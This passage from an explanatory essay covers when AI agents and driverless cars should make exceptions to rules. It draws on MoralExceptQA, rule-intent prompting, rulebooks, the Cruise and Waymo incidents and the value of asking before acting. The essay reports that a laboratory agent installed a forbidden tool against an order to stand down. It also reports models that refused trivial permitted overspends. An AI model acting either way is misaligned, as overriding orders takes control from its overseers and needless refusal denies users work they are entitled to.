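Fine-tuning made both models' decisions more like people's, and the effect carried over to new scenarios. After training, GPT-4o usually bought the flour at $10.01, with explanations such as "It's only a penny more". The models had learned something about which exceptions people accept, rather than simply becoming more lenient, because their refusal rates matched people's less well when the researchers shuffled the six versions of the scenarios than when they kept the true order.

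The evidence that explanations matter is weaker. Explanations helped GPT-4o a great deal, even though it trained on only 50 explanations per scenario and 303 bare answers. But Gemini did better with bare answers. The GPT-4o results also cover at most five scenarios, because OpenAI's system rejected the training data for the rest, apparently under its usage policies.

Matching the percentage of people who would make an exception is an awkward target for a model. About 60 per cent of people would deliver a pizza 10.01 miles away. A model that always delivered it would agree with the majority every time but still have a gap of 40 points. A model could close the gap by delivering at random 60 per cent of the time, but it would then treat identical customers differently. When the researchers removed the randomness from their fine-tuned models' answers, the models generally either always refused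 a given version or never did. A business would probably want that consistency, provided the models made the right choice.

### Giving the model better questions

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models could predict people's judgements about breaking rules. Its test, MoralExceptQA, contains 148 short stories about jumping queues, interfering with a neighbour's property and cannonballing into the pool at a summer camp. About 88 per cent of people would let a diabetic who urgently needed sugar go to the front of a queue, but under 5 per cent would let someone whose flight left in three hours do so.

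The camp's rule shows how much an exception can depend on the rule's purpose. In some stories the camp bans cannonballing because splashes ruin the children's art, and in others because the noise distracts the children. A small child who makes a big splash but little noise defeats only the first purpose. When the ban was meant to prevent splashing, 32 per cent of people would let that child jump. But when it was meant to prevent noise, 70 per cent would let a child jump to escape a bee, even though the noise might still distract the others.

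The researchers asked InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, about the purpose of the rule, whether the action violated it, and who would gain or lose. These questions raised the model's F1 score, which accounts for both wrongly allowed and wrongly forbidden actions, from 54 to 64 per cent. Random guessing scored 49 per cent. Without the questions, over 98 per cent of the model's errors came from sticking to the rule when people would have broken it. The model was particularly bad at identifying purposes, with an accuracy of 40 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for guessing. Interpreting a rule by its purpose is of little use if the model can't identify that purpose. Current models are far more capable, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

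Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, proposed a similar prompt called the Rule-Intent Distinction. It gives the model four steps:

1. Separate the user's underlying goal from the explicit rule.
2. Classify the rule as a hard constraint, for reasons such as safety or law, or as a soft guideline, such as a preference or budget.
3. Compare the harm from following the rule with the harm from breaking it.
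4. Decide, and justify the decision by referring to the earlier steps.

In one scenario, an agent with a $1,500 budget needs to buy a new employee a laptop that costs $1,501.50. GPT-4o refused to buy it both when asked directly and when told to think step by step. With the new prompt, it classified the budget as a soft guideline and bought the laptop.

GPT-4o gave the desired answer in 19 of 20 scenarios (95 per cent) with the new prompt, 16 (80 per cent) without it and 15 (75 per cent) when told to think step by step. The improvement amounts to only three or four scenarios with one model, and Khan also wrote the answer key. GPT-4o refused almost everything in the larger study, so its 80 per cent without any help is surprisingly high and suggests that many of Khan's scenarios were easier.

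In the one scenario where the prompted model's answer differed from the answer key, the key itself may be wrong. A user asks a home assistant to disable a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance. The key called for complying, but the model treated the rule against disabling safety devices as a hard constraint and refused. Khan argues that refusing was the better answer. If Khan is right, the key was wrong, and if not, the prompt made the model too strict. Either way, the result depends heavily on step 2, where the model decides for itself how binding its instructions are. A company that really can't exceed a $1,500 budget may not want an agent to reclassify that limit as flexible.

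### The case for firm rules

In the flour result, 92.3 per cent of people would have paid the extra cent. That is evidence of what the friend would probably want, but none of those people was the friend, and their opinion doesn't give an agent authority to spend the friend's money. The result therefore doesn't show that the models were wrong. A human shopper could also cover the extra cent themselves, but an agent has no money of its own, so anything it spends over the limit comes from somebody else.

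The same applies, more seriously, to the food aid case. Most participants would have helped the family with an income of $151, but a real welfare officer may have no power to do so. DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might follow policy more closely than the laypeople in their study, and that following it strictly may be preferable where exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many other people.

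Firm rules are also easier to check. Anyone can compare a receipt with a $10 limit, but judging whether an overspend was reasonable requires reconstructing what the agent knew in the shop and what the friend would have said. It is also harder to talk an agent out of a firm limit. If sellers learned that shopping agents treated $10 as roughly $10, some would charge $10.25. The laboratory agent in Cincinnati needed even less persuasion. Its own enthusiasm for a forbidden tool was enough to make it install the tool despite an order to stand down.

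Struchiner and colleagues describe an argument by the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer that applies particularly well to agents. Schauer argues that judges who follow a rule's text even when the result seems wrong decide faster and with less effort than judges who look for the best outcome each time. They may also make fewer mistakes overall, because reading a rule is easier than judging each case on its merits.

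Suppose a van makes 1,000 deliveries under a strict rule, and ten of them warrant an exception. The van recognises nine of the ten, but it also makes an exception for 5 per cent of the 990 ordinary deliveries, which is about 50. About 85 per cent of its exceptions are therefore mistakes, even though it judges each kind of delivery correctly at least 90 per cent of the time. Letting it make exceptions is worthwhile only if missing a genuine one does more than 5.5 times as much harm as making a mistaken one.

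Rules also help people who can't consult each other. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* describes a two-player game in which players who had an incentive to coordinate but couldn't communicate kept more closely to a rule's text. Two vans that meet at a narrow gate have a similar reason to follow the same written rule about who waits. If each instead works out what the rule is for, they may reach different answers. The legal theorists Alexander and Sherwin argue that even well-meaning people would have this problem, because they still disagree about what is right.

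### The case for judgement

The torn shirt is a better argument for judgement than the flour. A clothes company presumably restricts returns so that customers can't wear a shirt, damage it and get their money back. A customer who opens a parcel and finds a torn shirt hasn't done this. Several participants pointed out that the damage wasn't the customer's fault, and that a business is responsible for what it sends. An agent that refuses the return makes the customer pay for the company's mistake without protecting the company from any abuse.

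The policy's words don't even clearly require a refusal. "Original condition" could mean the condition in which the shirt arrived, and the customer is returning it in that condition. o1 took the phrase to mean the condition of an undamaged shirt, which is also reasonable. As Hart would have expected, the model still had to decide what the phrase meant even though it kept to the text. The purpose of the policy would have helped it choose between the two readings.

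Rigid mistakes can also spread further than lenient ones. A customer who gets an unreasonable answer from one shop assistant may find the next more sympathetic, but not if the same model answers every call and refuses every customer with a torn shirt. Mistaken leniency would spread in the same way, but a company is more likely to notice that it is giving away too much money than that its customers have stopped complaining and gone elsewhere.

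A better agent might wrongly see an exception in only 0.5 per cent of ordinary deliveries. Over the same 1,000 deliveries, it would make about five mistaken exceptions and still recognise nine genuine ones. Allowing exceptions would then be worthwhile unless a mistaken one did almost twice as much harm as a missed one. Schauer's argument is therefore stronger the more often an agent misjudges cases. Deciding how much freedom to give a particular agent requires measuring its errors, including those it makes in ordinary cases.

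### Where developers draw the line

Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to use judgement within limits, but they describe the limits differently. Anthropic's constitution bases them on danger, keeping firm rules for cases where mistakes would be severe or manipulation is likely. OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on what the user has authorised.

The difference matters for the flour. A one-cent mistake is trivial and nobody is trying to manipulate the shopper, so Anthropic's approach seems to leave the decision to the shopper's judgement. Under OpenAI's approach, the answer depends largely on whether the friend's $10 was a rough guide to price or the most the shopper was allowed to spend. The two approaches differ less on the torn shirt, because accepting it probably serves the purpose of the company's policy, and the company has already given the agent the job of handling returns.

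Neither approach removes the need to interpret. Somebody still has to decide how severe is too severe, or where the agreed scope ends.

### Judging a particular exception

In most of the cases above, an agent can compare the harm that following the rule would do with how far the exception would depart from it. It can also ask whether anyone could reverse the exception later, who would be worse off, and whether there is time to reach whoever gave the instruction. The responses in the table are judgements, not experimental results.

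| Case | Harm from keeping the rule | Reversible? | Who bears the cost of an exception? | Giver within reach? | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mechanic needs to open the empty hatch | A delayed repair | Yes | Nobody | Yes | Open it |
| Flour costs one cent too much | No cake | Usually, by returning the flour | The friend | Usually | Send a message, and buy it if no reply comes |
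| A shirt arrived torn | The customer loses the price of the shirt | Mostly | The company | Yes | Accept it, and report the gap in the policy |
| A family earns $1 too much for immediate food aid | A wait of up to 45 days | Hardly | The public | Yes | Refer it urgently to someone with the power to decide |

The flour and the food aid application are each only slightly over a limit, by a cent and a dollar, but the responses differ. The friend can forgive an extra cent, and the shopper can return the flour. A welfare officer's agent has no authority to forgive the dollar on the public's behalf, and the family can't easily repay food it has eaten. But refusing the family also does much more harm, so the agent shouldn't just reject the application and move on to the next.

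An agent has to consider whether it could undo the harm from following a rule as well as the harm from breaking it. Suppose a man runs out of number 12 and tells the van that the patient is inside, struggling to breathe, and needs the inhaler in the parcel. The pharmacist's rule is to open the hatch only for the patient. The man may be a frightened relative, but a thief could tell the same story. The van should call the pharmacist and an ambulance at once. If the pharmacist doesn't answer, giving the inhaler to a thief would mean that the pharmacy had to replace it and the patient lost some privacy, whereas refusing a relative could lead to the patient's death. If the parcel held strong painkillers instead, giving it to the wrong person could kill someone, and the patient would not have a comparable emergency that required them within minutes.

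The van can reason this way only if the rule is a soft constraint. If the pharmacist has made it a hard one, the van must keep the hatch shut and rely on the ambulance, even though most people watching would open it. A hard constraint prevents a thief from talking the van into opening the hatch, but it also rules out exceptions like this one. The pharmacist should decide whether to accept that tradeoff before the van leaves the depot.

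## What should a vehicle do when it cannot keep all its rules?

A vehicle in traffic sometimes has no available movement that satisfies every rule. If a truck blocks a van's lane, the van may have to choose between crossing a solid line, squeezing past a cyclist, and staying where it is, which holds up everyone behind it and may also break a rule.

Driverless cars have fallback rules for when normal driving fails, such as pulling over after a crash or waiting for help when unsure. In San Francisco, rules like these made matters worse when a car moved instead of staying still, and again two years later when many cars did not move as they should have.

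### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane, run by the General Motors company Cruise. The robotaxi could not have predicted the first collision, according to an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, summarised in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. It slowed slightly, hit the woman and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that it then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with her underneath. The robotaxi dragged her about six metres. She survived with severe injuries.

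Pulling over after a side impact is usually sensible, because a car that stops in a live lane can cause a second crash. But the rule assumes the car can move without hurting anyone. According to Reuters' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* (2024), Exponent found that the car drove on because it had misidentified the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her, and its own location.

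Cruise recalled its cars the following month and changed the software so that they would stay still after a similar collision. In effect, a car that has just hit someone now needs evidence that it is safe to move. It shouldn't assume that the space beneath it is clear just because it has no record of a person there. The drawback is that some cars will block a lane after a harmless bump. Regulators had meanwhile revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually stopped operating, as Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) recounts.

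### Waymo in the power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's robotaxis have a rule to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote employee before it goes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

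The checks depended on only a few cars sending requests at once. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and cars stood waiting in the road. Suppose ten employees can each answer one request a minute. At eight requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At fifteen, the queue grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the last of them will wait half an hour.

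SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported in its summary of a city hearing on the outage that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. But Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts the number of Waymo cars in the whole Bay Area at just over 800, so the larger number may include cars that stalled more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

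Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Each car that sent a confirmation request was working as Waymo had designed it to.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages. A Waymo director explains in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that the company can now message the whole fleet during a broad outage, and the cars then cross dark junctions without asking anyone. This removes the bottleneck but depends on the message getting through. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that if a power cut also took down wireless networks, the cars could receive no remote help at all. An earthquake might knock out both power and wireless networks.

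Neither "clear the road" nor "stay still until you are sure" is therefore a safe fallback in every situation. A car has to compare what each would do in the situation it faces, so it needs a way to rank the harms.

### Wrong priorities on the freeway

Waymo's next problem was more directly about ranking. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 cars because they could drive at speed into construction zones on freeways. The company gave two causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. Some cars failed to recognise the zone, and others entered it because they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

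The two causes led to incidents in different places, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drove past signs for closed ramps without recognising them. In the San Francisco area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes because they gave priority to avoiding something else. Nobody was hurt. Better sign recognition would help in Phoenix, but a car that recognises cones perfectly can still drive between them if its software ranks another danger higher.

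A separate recall in May covered Waymo cars that "may slow but not stop" on faster roads when they detect a flooded lane that might be impassable, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Here too, the cars detected the hazard but responded too weakly.

Waymo updated its software and returned to freeways in July. In November, three of its cars entered a closed section of a freeway near Burlingame, and another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, as reported in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo also suspended freeway driving in its other US markets, according to Engadget's *Waymo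 is pausing all freeway rides*.

### How a rulebook works

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the self-driving car company nuTonomy used to make priorities explicit. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities between them. Each rule gives every possible trajectory a score for how badly the trajectory violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. A trajectory includes the movements of everyone in the scene as well as the car's own.

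How a rule scores violations matters because the car may have to break it. Suppose the speed limit is 45 km/h. A rule that scores 0 for compliance and 1 for any violation treats one second at 46 km/h the same as an hour at 90 km/h, so it doesn't favor a smaller or shorter violation when the car must exceed the limit. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess. Under the second method, ten seconds at up to 5 km/h over the limit would score 50, and ten seconds at up to 30 km/h over would score 300. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as it can.

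The rulebook then compares trajectories as follows. Trajectory *x* is at least as good as trajectory *y* if:

for every rule *r* with *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), there is a higher-priority rule *r′* with *r′*(*x*) < *r′*(*y*)

A trajectory may do worse on one rule only if it does better on a more important one. The method never excludes a trajectory for breaking a rule, so the car can still look for the least terrible option when all of them are terrible.

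If all the rules are ranked in a single order, the car compares two trajectories on the top rule and moves down to the next rule only if they tie. Engineers already used this kind of comparison in minimum-violation planning, a family of methods for cases where no plan satisfies every rule. The planner builds a network of possible movements and searches it for the path that violates the rules least, as defined by a rulebook.

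### A truck in the lane

Suppose a truck has stopped in the car's lane, with a cyclist beside it. The car has three options. The figures are invented.

| Option | People: clearance missing | Line: distance across it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the truck | 0 m | 0 m | 300 s |
| Pass wide | 0 m | 25 m | 0 s |
| Pass close | 0.4 m | 0 m | 0 s |

The engineers rank people first, the solid line second and delay third. Passing close does worst on the first rule, so the car rejects it. Waiting and passing wide do equally well on that rule, but waiting does better on the second, so the car waits without considering delay. If the truck had broken down and nobody was coming to move it, the car would wait forever.

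The engineers now add a rule against blocking traffic for more than 60 seconds, scored by the seconds beyond 60. They rank it below the rule on people and above the rule on the line. Waiting scores 240 on the new rule, and both ways of passing score zero. Passing close still scores worse than the other two options on people. Passing wide and waiting still score the same on people, but passing wide scores better on blocking, so the car passes wide and crosses the line.

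This order lets the car cross the line to pass a stopped truck, although no rule states that exception. The line rule is unchanged and still gives the crossing a score of 25. The exception comes from the position of a different rule, so an investigator who wanted to know why the car crossed would have to read the whole order.

The exception also applies to cases other than the truck. Suppose the car has been queuing at a level crossing for three minutes with other cars behind it. If the blocking rule counts any long stop with traffic behind, the car has just as good a reason to cross the line and overtake the queue. The engineers would have to narrow the rule, for example by excluding stops behind vehicles that are waiting their own turn.

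Censi and colleagues proved that adding a rule below all the others never reverses a preference the rulebook already had. A rule added anywhere else may reverse one. But the blocking rule wouldn't have moved the car if it had been added at the bottom, because the line rule above it would still have kept the car behind the truck. Any new rule ranked high enough to get the car past the truck could therefore change its behaviour elsewhere, so the engineers would need to retest old situations.

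Strict orders also produce odd results near a threshold. The car waits if it expects the truck to leave in 60 seconds, but if it expects 61, it crosses 25 metres of solid line to avoid one second of blocking. Its choice depends heavily on a forecast that nobody can make to the second.

### Priorities or weights?

The alternative is to add up penalties, but then a long enough delay can make the car pass a cyclist too closely. Suppose each second of delay adds 1 point, each metre across the line adds 10, and each metre of missing clearance adds 500. Waiting then totals 300 points, passing wide 250 and passing close 200, so the car passes close. Doubling the weight on clearance raises the total for passing close to 400, so the car passes wide instead. If oncoming traffic ruled out passing wide, however, the car would still pass too close whenever it expected to wait more than 400 seconds, and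 a higher weight would only raise that threshold.

If a strict ranking of rules puts people's safety first, no delay can justify passing the cyclist too closely. This protects the cyclist, but the car would wait an hour to avoid passing one centimetre too close. Much therefore depends on how the engineers define enough clearance.

In a rulebook, engineers can give two rules equal rank and combine them into one weighted score. The car can then balance comfort against progress without sacrificing a cyclist's safety for either, because safety ranks higher.

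Censi and colleagues tried a similar overtaking problem on the planning system for one of nuTonomy's research cars. When clearance ranked above staying in lane, the planned path crossed the lane boundary and left enough room around a stationary vehicle. With the order reversed, it stayed in the lane and passed too close. Each path was correct under the rulebook that produced it, so the test couldn't show which order was better.

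### Leaving rules unranked

The engineers don't have to rank every pair of rules. Suppose they rank the rule about people above the rules about the line and delay, but don't rank those two against each other. Waiting and passing wide are then both better than passing close. Neither is better than the other, because they do equally well on the rule about people, but waiting does worse on delay and passing wide does worse on the line.

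Censi and colleagues treat this as an advantage. A regulator could require every car to put the cyclist first and let each manufacturer decide the rest. The car must still do something, so the manufacturer has to add a priority or some way of breaking ties. Differences between brands are harmless when they concern something like how gently to brake, but they matter more when other road users need to predict a car's behaviour. A motorcyclist behind the truck would want to know whether the car ahead is about to wait or pull out.

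### Who should set the order?

Censi and colleagues want national or global regulations, made after public debate, to settle the most important priorities, which concern safety and liability. They think engineers shouldn't choose these.

One of their own tests is a good argument for this. A car travelling at 9.5 metres per second suddenly detects two vehicles approaching slowly about 12 metres ahead, one coming the wrong way in its own lane and the other in the oncoming lane. The car can brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needs about 12.9 metres to stop and can't avoid a crash. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When the rulebook ranked collisions that would be the car's fault as worse than those caused by somebody else, the car stayed in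 its lane, where the impact would be faster.

A manufacturer has an interest in the order of rules that reduces its liability. That order also protects a driver who has done nothing wrong, because swerving would move the crash onto them. People disagree about whether a vehicle should hit an innocent driver to make a crash less severe, and a company's engineers have no special authority to decide.

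nuTonomy's working rulebooks had about 15 rules, but Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. The public would have a lot to debate, because 200 rules form 19,900 pairs. The researchers would sort the rules into about a dozen priority groups, which leaves only 66 pairs of groups to rank. Legislators could plausibly discuss that many, although they would also have to check which rules belonged in each group.

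Traffic law resolves some of these conflicts with written exceptions. Britain's Highway Code, for example, allows drivers to cross a solid white centre line if they need to pass a stationary vehicle and the road is clear. There, passing the truck wide should not count as a violation of the line rule, and the car wouldn't need the blocking rule to get past. In a place with no such exception, a company that added the blocking rule would be deciding in advance to break the law whenever a delay exceeded a minute. Human drivers sometimes make that choice, but each decides individually, whereas a fleet would decide the same way every time.

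Rules adopted in April 2026 give Californian regulators more power over such choices. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that under these rules, police can cite a company for its cars' traffic violations and the DMV can place targeted restrictions on a fleet. Waymo's freeway ban works like a hard constraint that overrides the cars' other priorities. The ban is crude because it also stops trips on freeways with no roadworks, but anyone can check whether a car is on a freeway.

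Regulators also need accurate information to judge whether an order works. Cruise at first told some regulators only that its car had stopped after hitting the woman, according to Fortune. At the hearing on the power cut, Waymo's representatives declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how many remote staff the company had per car, according to SFCTA.

### Harm that no rule measures

A rulebook can compare only the outcomes that the car predicts. If the Cruise car's top rule had been to minimize the energy transferred to human bodies, it would probably still have pulled over, because its model of the scene contained a side impact and nobody underneath. Pulling over would not have counted as breaking the rule meant to protect the pedestrian, so reordering the rules wouldn't have helped. The landing logic at Warsaw had a similar weakness. Its designers had ranked safety sensibly, but the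 sensors did not register that the aircraft had landed.

Other harms appear only when many cars make the same choice. One robotaxi waiting at a dark junction causes a short delay, which may reasonably count as less serious than a risky crossing under a rule that scores each car's own delay. Hundreds of cars waiting can block an ambulance. Smith noticed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could mean freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. A fleet operator could add a rule that scores how many of its cars have already stopped nearby, but someone would have to anticipate the need for it before the power failed.

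### Conflicts that nobody ranked

Jones, Wray and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, consider what an agent needs in order to handle a conflict its designers didn't foresee. They propose five steps:

1. Recognise that the conflict is new, before acting on existing habits.
2. Work out what kind of conflict it is.
3. Look for further information that might bear on it.
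4. Propose several courses of action, evaluate them and choose one.
5. Carry it out while checking whether the conflict has gone away.

Different kinds of conflict need different remedies. If two rules contradict each other outright, someone can often fix them in advance. Rules that are generally compatible may still compete for the same time or space on a particular day, as they do behind the truck. The agent may also lack information. Jones and colleagues list seven kinds of knowledge that an agent needs for the five steps, and the table applies them to the blocked lane.

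| What the agent needs to know | Example at the blocked lane |
|---|---|
| Its constraints, and different ways to frame them | Keeping off the line is a legal duty, while delay is a cost |
| Preferences that depend on the situation | Giving way matters more once the cyclist has started to pull out |
| What actions are possible, including unusual ones | The car could turn round and use another street |
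| What is happening now | The truck's driver has walked away |
| How reliable its information is | A police officer's signal counts for more than a passer-by's |
| Whether an option would help | Sounding the horn won't move an empty truck |
| What kind of conflict it faces | The problem is a shortage of space |

The researchers developed the list using simulations of an autonomous naval ship. In one, pirates attack four merchant ships at once and the naval ship can reach only one in time. It has the same duty to all four, so ranking its duties can't help it choose. Across 1,000 simulated attacks, the naval ship prevented more ransom payments when it considered both the likely ransom and its chance of arriving in time than when it went to the nearest merchant ship or the one with the highest ransom.

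In another simulation, a sailor falls overboard while the ship is under urgent orders to return to port with limited fuel. Under a policy that weighed the value of a rescue against the value of returning, the ship sometimes abandoned a sailor it had already spotted. Jones and colleagues argue that people regard rescue as a duty once they have found someone. A policy that let the ship give up only while the sailor was still missing did almost as well overall.

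Jones and colleagues say that rulebooks partly meet one of the seven requirements, the one about preferences, and none of the others. This seems a little harsh, because a rulebook contains scores as well as priorities. A rule that scored expected ransom losses could settle the choice between the four merchant ships, and a high-priority rule against abandoning a sailor in sight would prevent the ship from turning back. But somebody would have to write those rules beforehand, and Jones and colleagues are concerned with conflicts that nobody has written rules for.

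Their most useful suggestion for the blocked lane is to look for another option before deciding which rule to break. In another scenario, the naval ship must choose between stopping pirates and inspecting an unidentified object adrift at sea. It sends a small drone to mark the object with a beacon, deals with the pirates and comes back later. Similarly, suppose the car behind the truck can legally turn round and reach its destination by another street, with a delay of 120 seconds. Turning round scores zero on people and on the line, and causes less delay than waiting. The car would turn round even under the original order, and the engineers wouldn't have needed the blocking rule for this case.

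Jones and colleagues didn't ask people what they would expect the ship to do, so the list of requirements rests on the researchers' own analysis of what is reasonable. They don't claim that it covers every conflict, and they found no existing system that meets all seven requirements. Searching for new information and options also takes time. A car behind a parked truck may have a minute to do this, but the one in nuTonomy's collision test had less than two seconds, so its engineers had to set the order of its rules in advance.

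## When should an agent stop or ask?

A car two seconds from a collision has to decide alone, but a van at a barrier usually has time to phone somebody. Suppose a pharmacist tells the van to deliver glass vials to number 12 by Mill Street, and the van finds the street closed. It can take High Street, which is cobbled, or it can wait or ask. The pharmacist may have chosen Mill Street only because it is shorter, or because cobbles can break the vials.

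### What a question is worth

Suppose taking High Street is worth 10 points if the pharmacist only wants the parcel delivered, but −30 if they want that street avoided. Waiting is worth 0. Asking loses 2 points because it interrupts the pharmacist. After asking, the van takes High Street if the pharmacist agrees and waits if they don't.

Let *p* be the probability that the pharmacist wanted High Street avoided. The expected value of each option, meaning its average over many mornings like this one, is:

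- taking High Street: 10(1 − *p*) − 30*p*
- asking: 10(1 − *p*) − 2
- waiting: 0

| Chance that the pharmacist wanted High Street avoided | Take High Street | Ask | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.2 | 7.8 | 0 | Take High Street |
| 20% | 2 | 6 | 0 | Ask |
| 50% | −10 | 3 | 0 | Ask |
| 90% | −26 | −1 | 0 | Wait |

At 20 per cent, the detour is still better than waiting, but asking is better than either. Asking means a loss of 2 but avoids a loss of 30 with probability *p*, so it is worthwhile when 30*p* is more than 2. Below about 6.7 per cent, the van should just take High Street. Above 80 per cent, the pharmacist is so unlikely to agree that the van should wait without asking.

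The threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the van carried only bandages and a wrong detour lost 3 points, asking would be better than taking High Street only when *p* was above about 67 per cent. A van that planned for the worst case, as the robot that avoided lava did, would never take High Street without asking.

The van also has to estimate *p*. If it puts *p* at 5 per cent when the real figure is 20, it takes High Street and gets an average of 2 points instead of 6. None of this applies if the pharmacist has made avoiding High Street a hard constraint.

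### Delay, silence and too many questions

An answer can arrive too late to be useful. Suppose the delivery loses half a point of value for every minute the van waits for a reply. When *p* is 20 per cent, asking is worth 6 if the pharmacist replies immediately, but only 2 if the reply takes ten minutes. In that case, the van would do equally well by taking High Street at once.

The pharmacist may also not reply. If the van takes High Street when there is no reply, asking is worth 6 points multiplied by the chance of a reply. Asking is therefore better than going immediately only if that chance is above one in three. This ignores any time lost waiting for a reply.

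An agent that asks and gets no answer has not been given permission. An unanswered call leaves *p* at 20 per cent, so the van may take High Street only if it would have been allowed to take that risk without calling. The laboratory agent in Cincinnati mentioned approval but left no time for anyone to refuse.

Too many questions can make the answers worthless. A pharmacist who receives thirty a morning may start approving requests without reading them. If the pharmacist approves everything, asking at a *p* of 20 per cent is worth 0, which is worse than taking High Street without asking. The pharmacy would also have a record of the pharmacist approving a decision they never considered.

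The van can reduce the burden by asking before it leaves the depot whether it may use High Street whenever Mill Street is closed. If one answer covers ten closures, the penalty for asking falls to 0.2 points per closure, and asking is worthwhile when *p* is above about 0.7 per cent. But a general answer may not suit every load, because a pharmacist who agreed with bandages in mind might have refused for glass vials.

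### When stopping is dangerous

Waiting may also do harm. If the patient needs insulin by noon, waiting might be worth −20 instead of 0. A refusal from the pharmacist then helps less, because waiting is also bad. Asking is now better than taking High Street only when *p* is above 20 per cent, three times the original threshold.

A vehicle that needs to stop and ask should first move to a place where it can wait safely, provided that moving is safe. Stalled robotaxis in San Francisco blocked emergency crews while waiting for confirmation, and a van that stopped on a level crossing to phone the pharmacist could do far more harm than a detour would.

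Software agents can do harm by stopping partway through a task. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as cancelling a flight and rebooking the traveller on another. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. This left the traveller with no flight, so stopping then was worse than refusing at the start. An agent should check the whole task and ask its questions before the first step that it can't undo.

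If the agent has already taken that step, it should tell the user immediately and protect what it can, for example by holding a seat if that is free and within its authority. Stopping without telling anyone is also a failure. A van that waits silently at the barrier doesn't damage the vials, but the pharmacist won't know to send a cyclist.

### Finding the right question

An agent can't ask about an assumption it hasn't noticed. Boteanu, Arkin and colleagues (2017), in *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction*, built a system that used failed plans to find such assumptions. Their robot sorted and stacked coloured cubes on a table. It worked as follows:

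1. The system translates an instruction into temporal logic. "Pick up the blue cube with your right hand" becomes a goal of repeatedly picking up the cube, with a rule that the robot can't do so when it detects no blue cube or its gripper is full.
2. It tries to build a controller that achieves the goal whatever happens around the robot. It does this by treating the surroundings as the robot's opponent in a game.
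3. If no such controller exists, it adds what the robot currently detects, such as a blue cube on the table, and tries again.
4. If that also fails, it works out how the opponent could win. The opponent might keep the blue cube out of reach for ever.
5. It finds an assumption that would rule this out and turns it into a question: "Will the blue block remain within reach?"
6. If the user says yes, it adds the assumption and tries again. It continues until it has a working controller or the user has rejected every question.

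In Boteanu and colleagues' system, the robot asks only when it can't guarantee success, and the user doesn't need to know any logic. The questions were kept short to reduce the burden on the user, but some combined two conditions, such as whether the red cube would stay within reach and whether the user would remove the block on top of it. A user who could promise only one of these had no way to say so.

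The researchers collected 60 instructions for the two tasks. After training on all 60, the language model fully interpreted 42 of the same 60, so even this result doesn't show how it would handle new wording. They demonstrated the questions on a real robot, but they measured the interpretation of instructions, not whether the questions improved the robot's work.

A more basic problem for the van is that the system asks only when it can't find a plan that is certain to work. If High Street is open, the van has a workable plan, so it won't ask whether the pharmacist would object to it. The method can identify missing facts about the world, but not objections to a plan that would succeed.

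Newer methods cover more kinds of problems. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 55 studies of language-model agents and identifies 36 types of failure. One type is an ambiguous goal, as when a music student tells a tutoring program "this is too slow" and could mean the playback or the pace of the lessons. In another, the goal is clear but the target isn't, as when a user says "click this button" and the screen shows several. The agent should ask what the user wants in the first case and which object they mean in the second.

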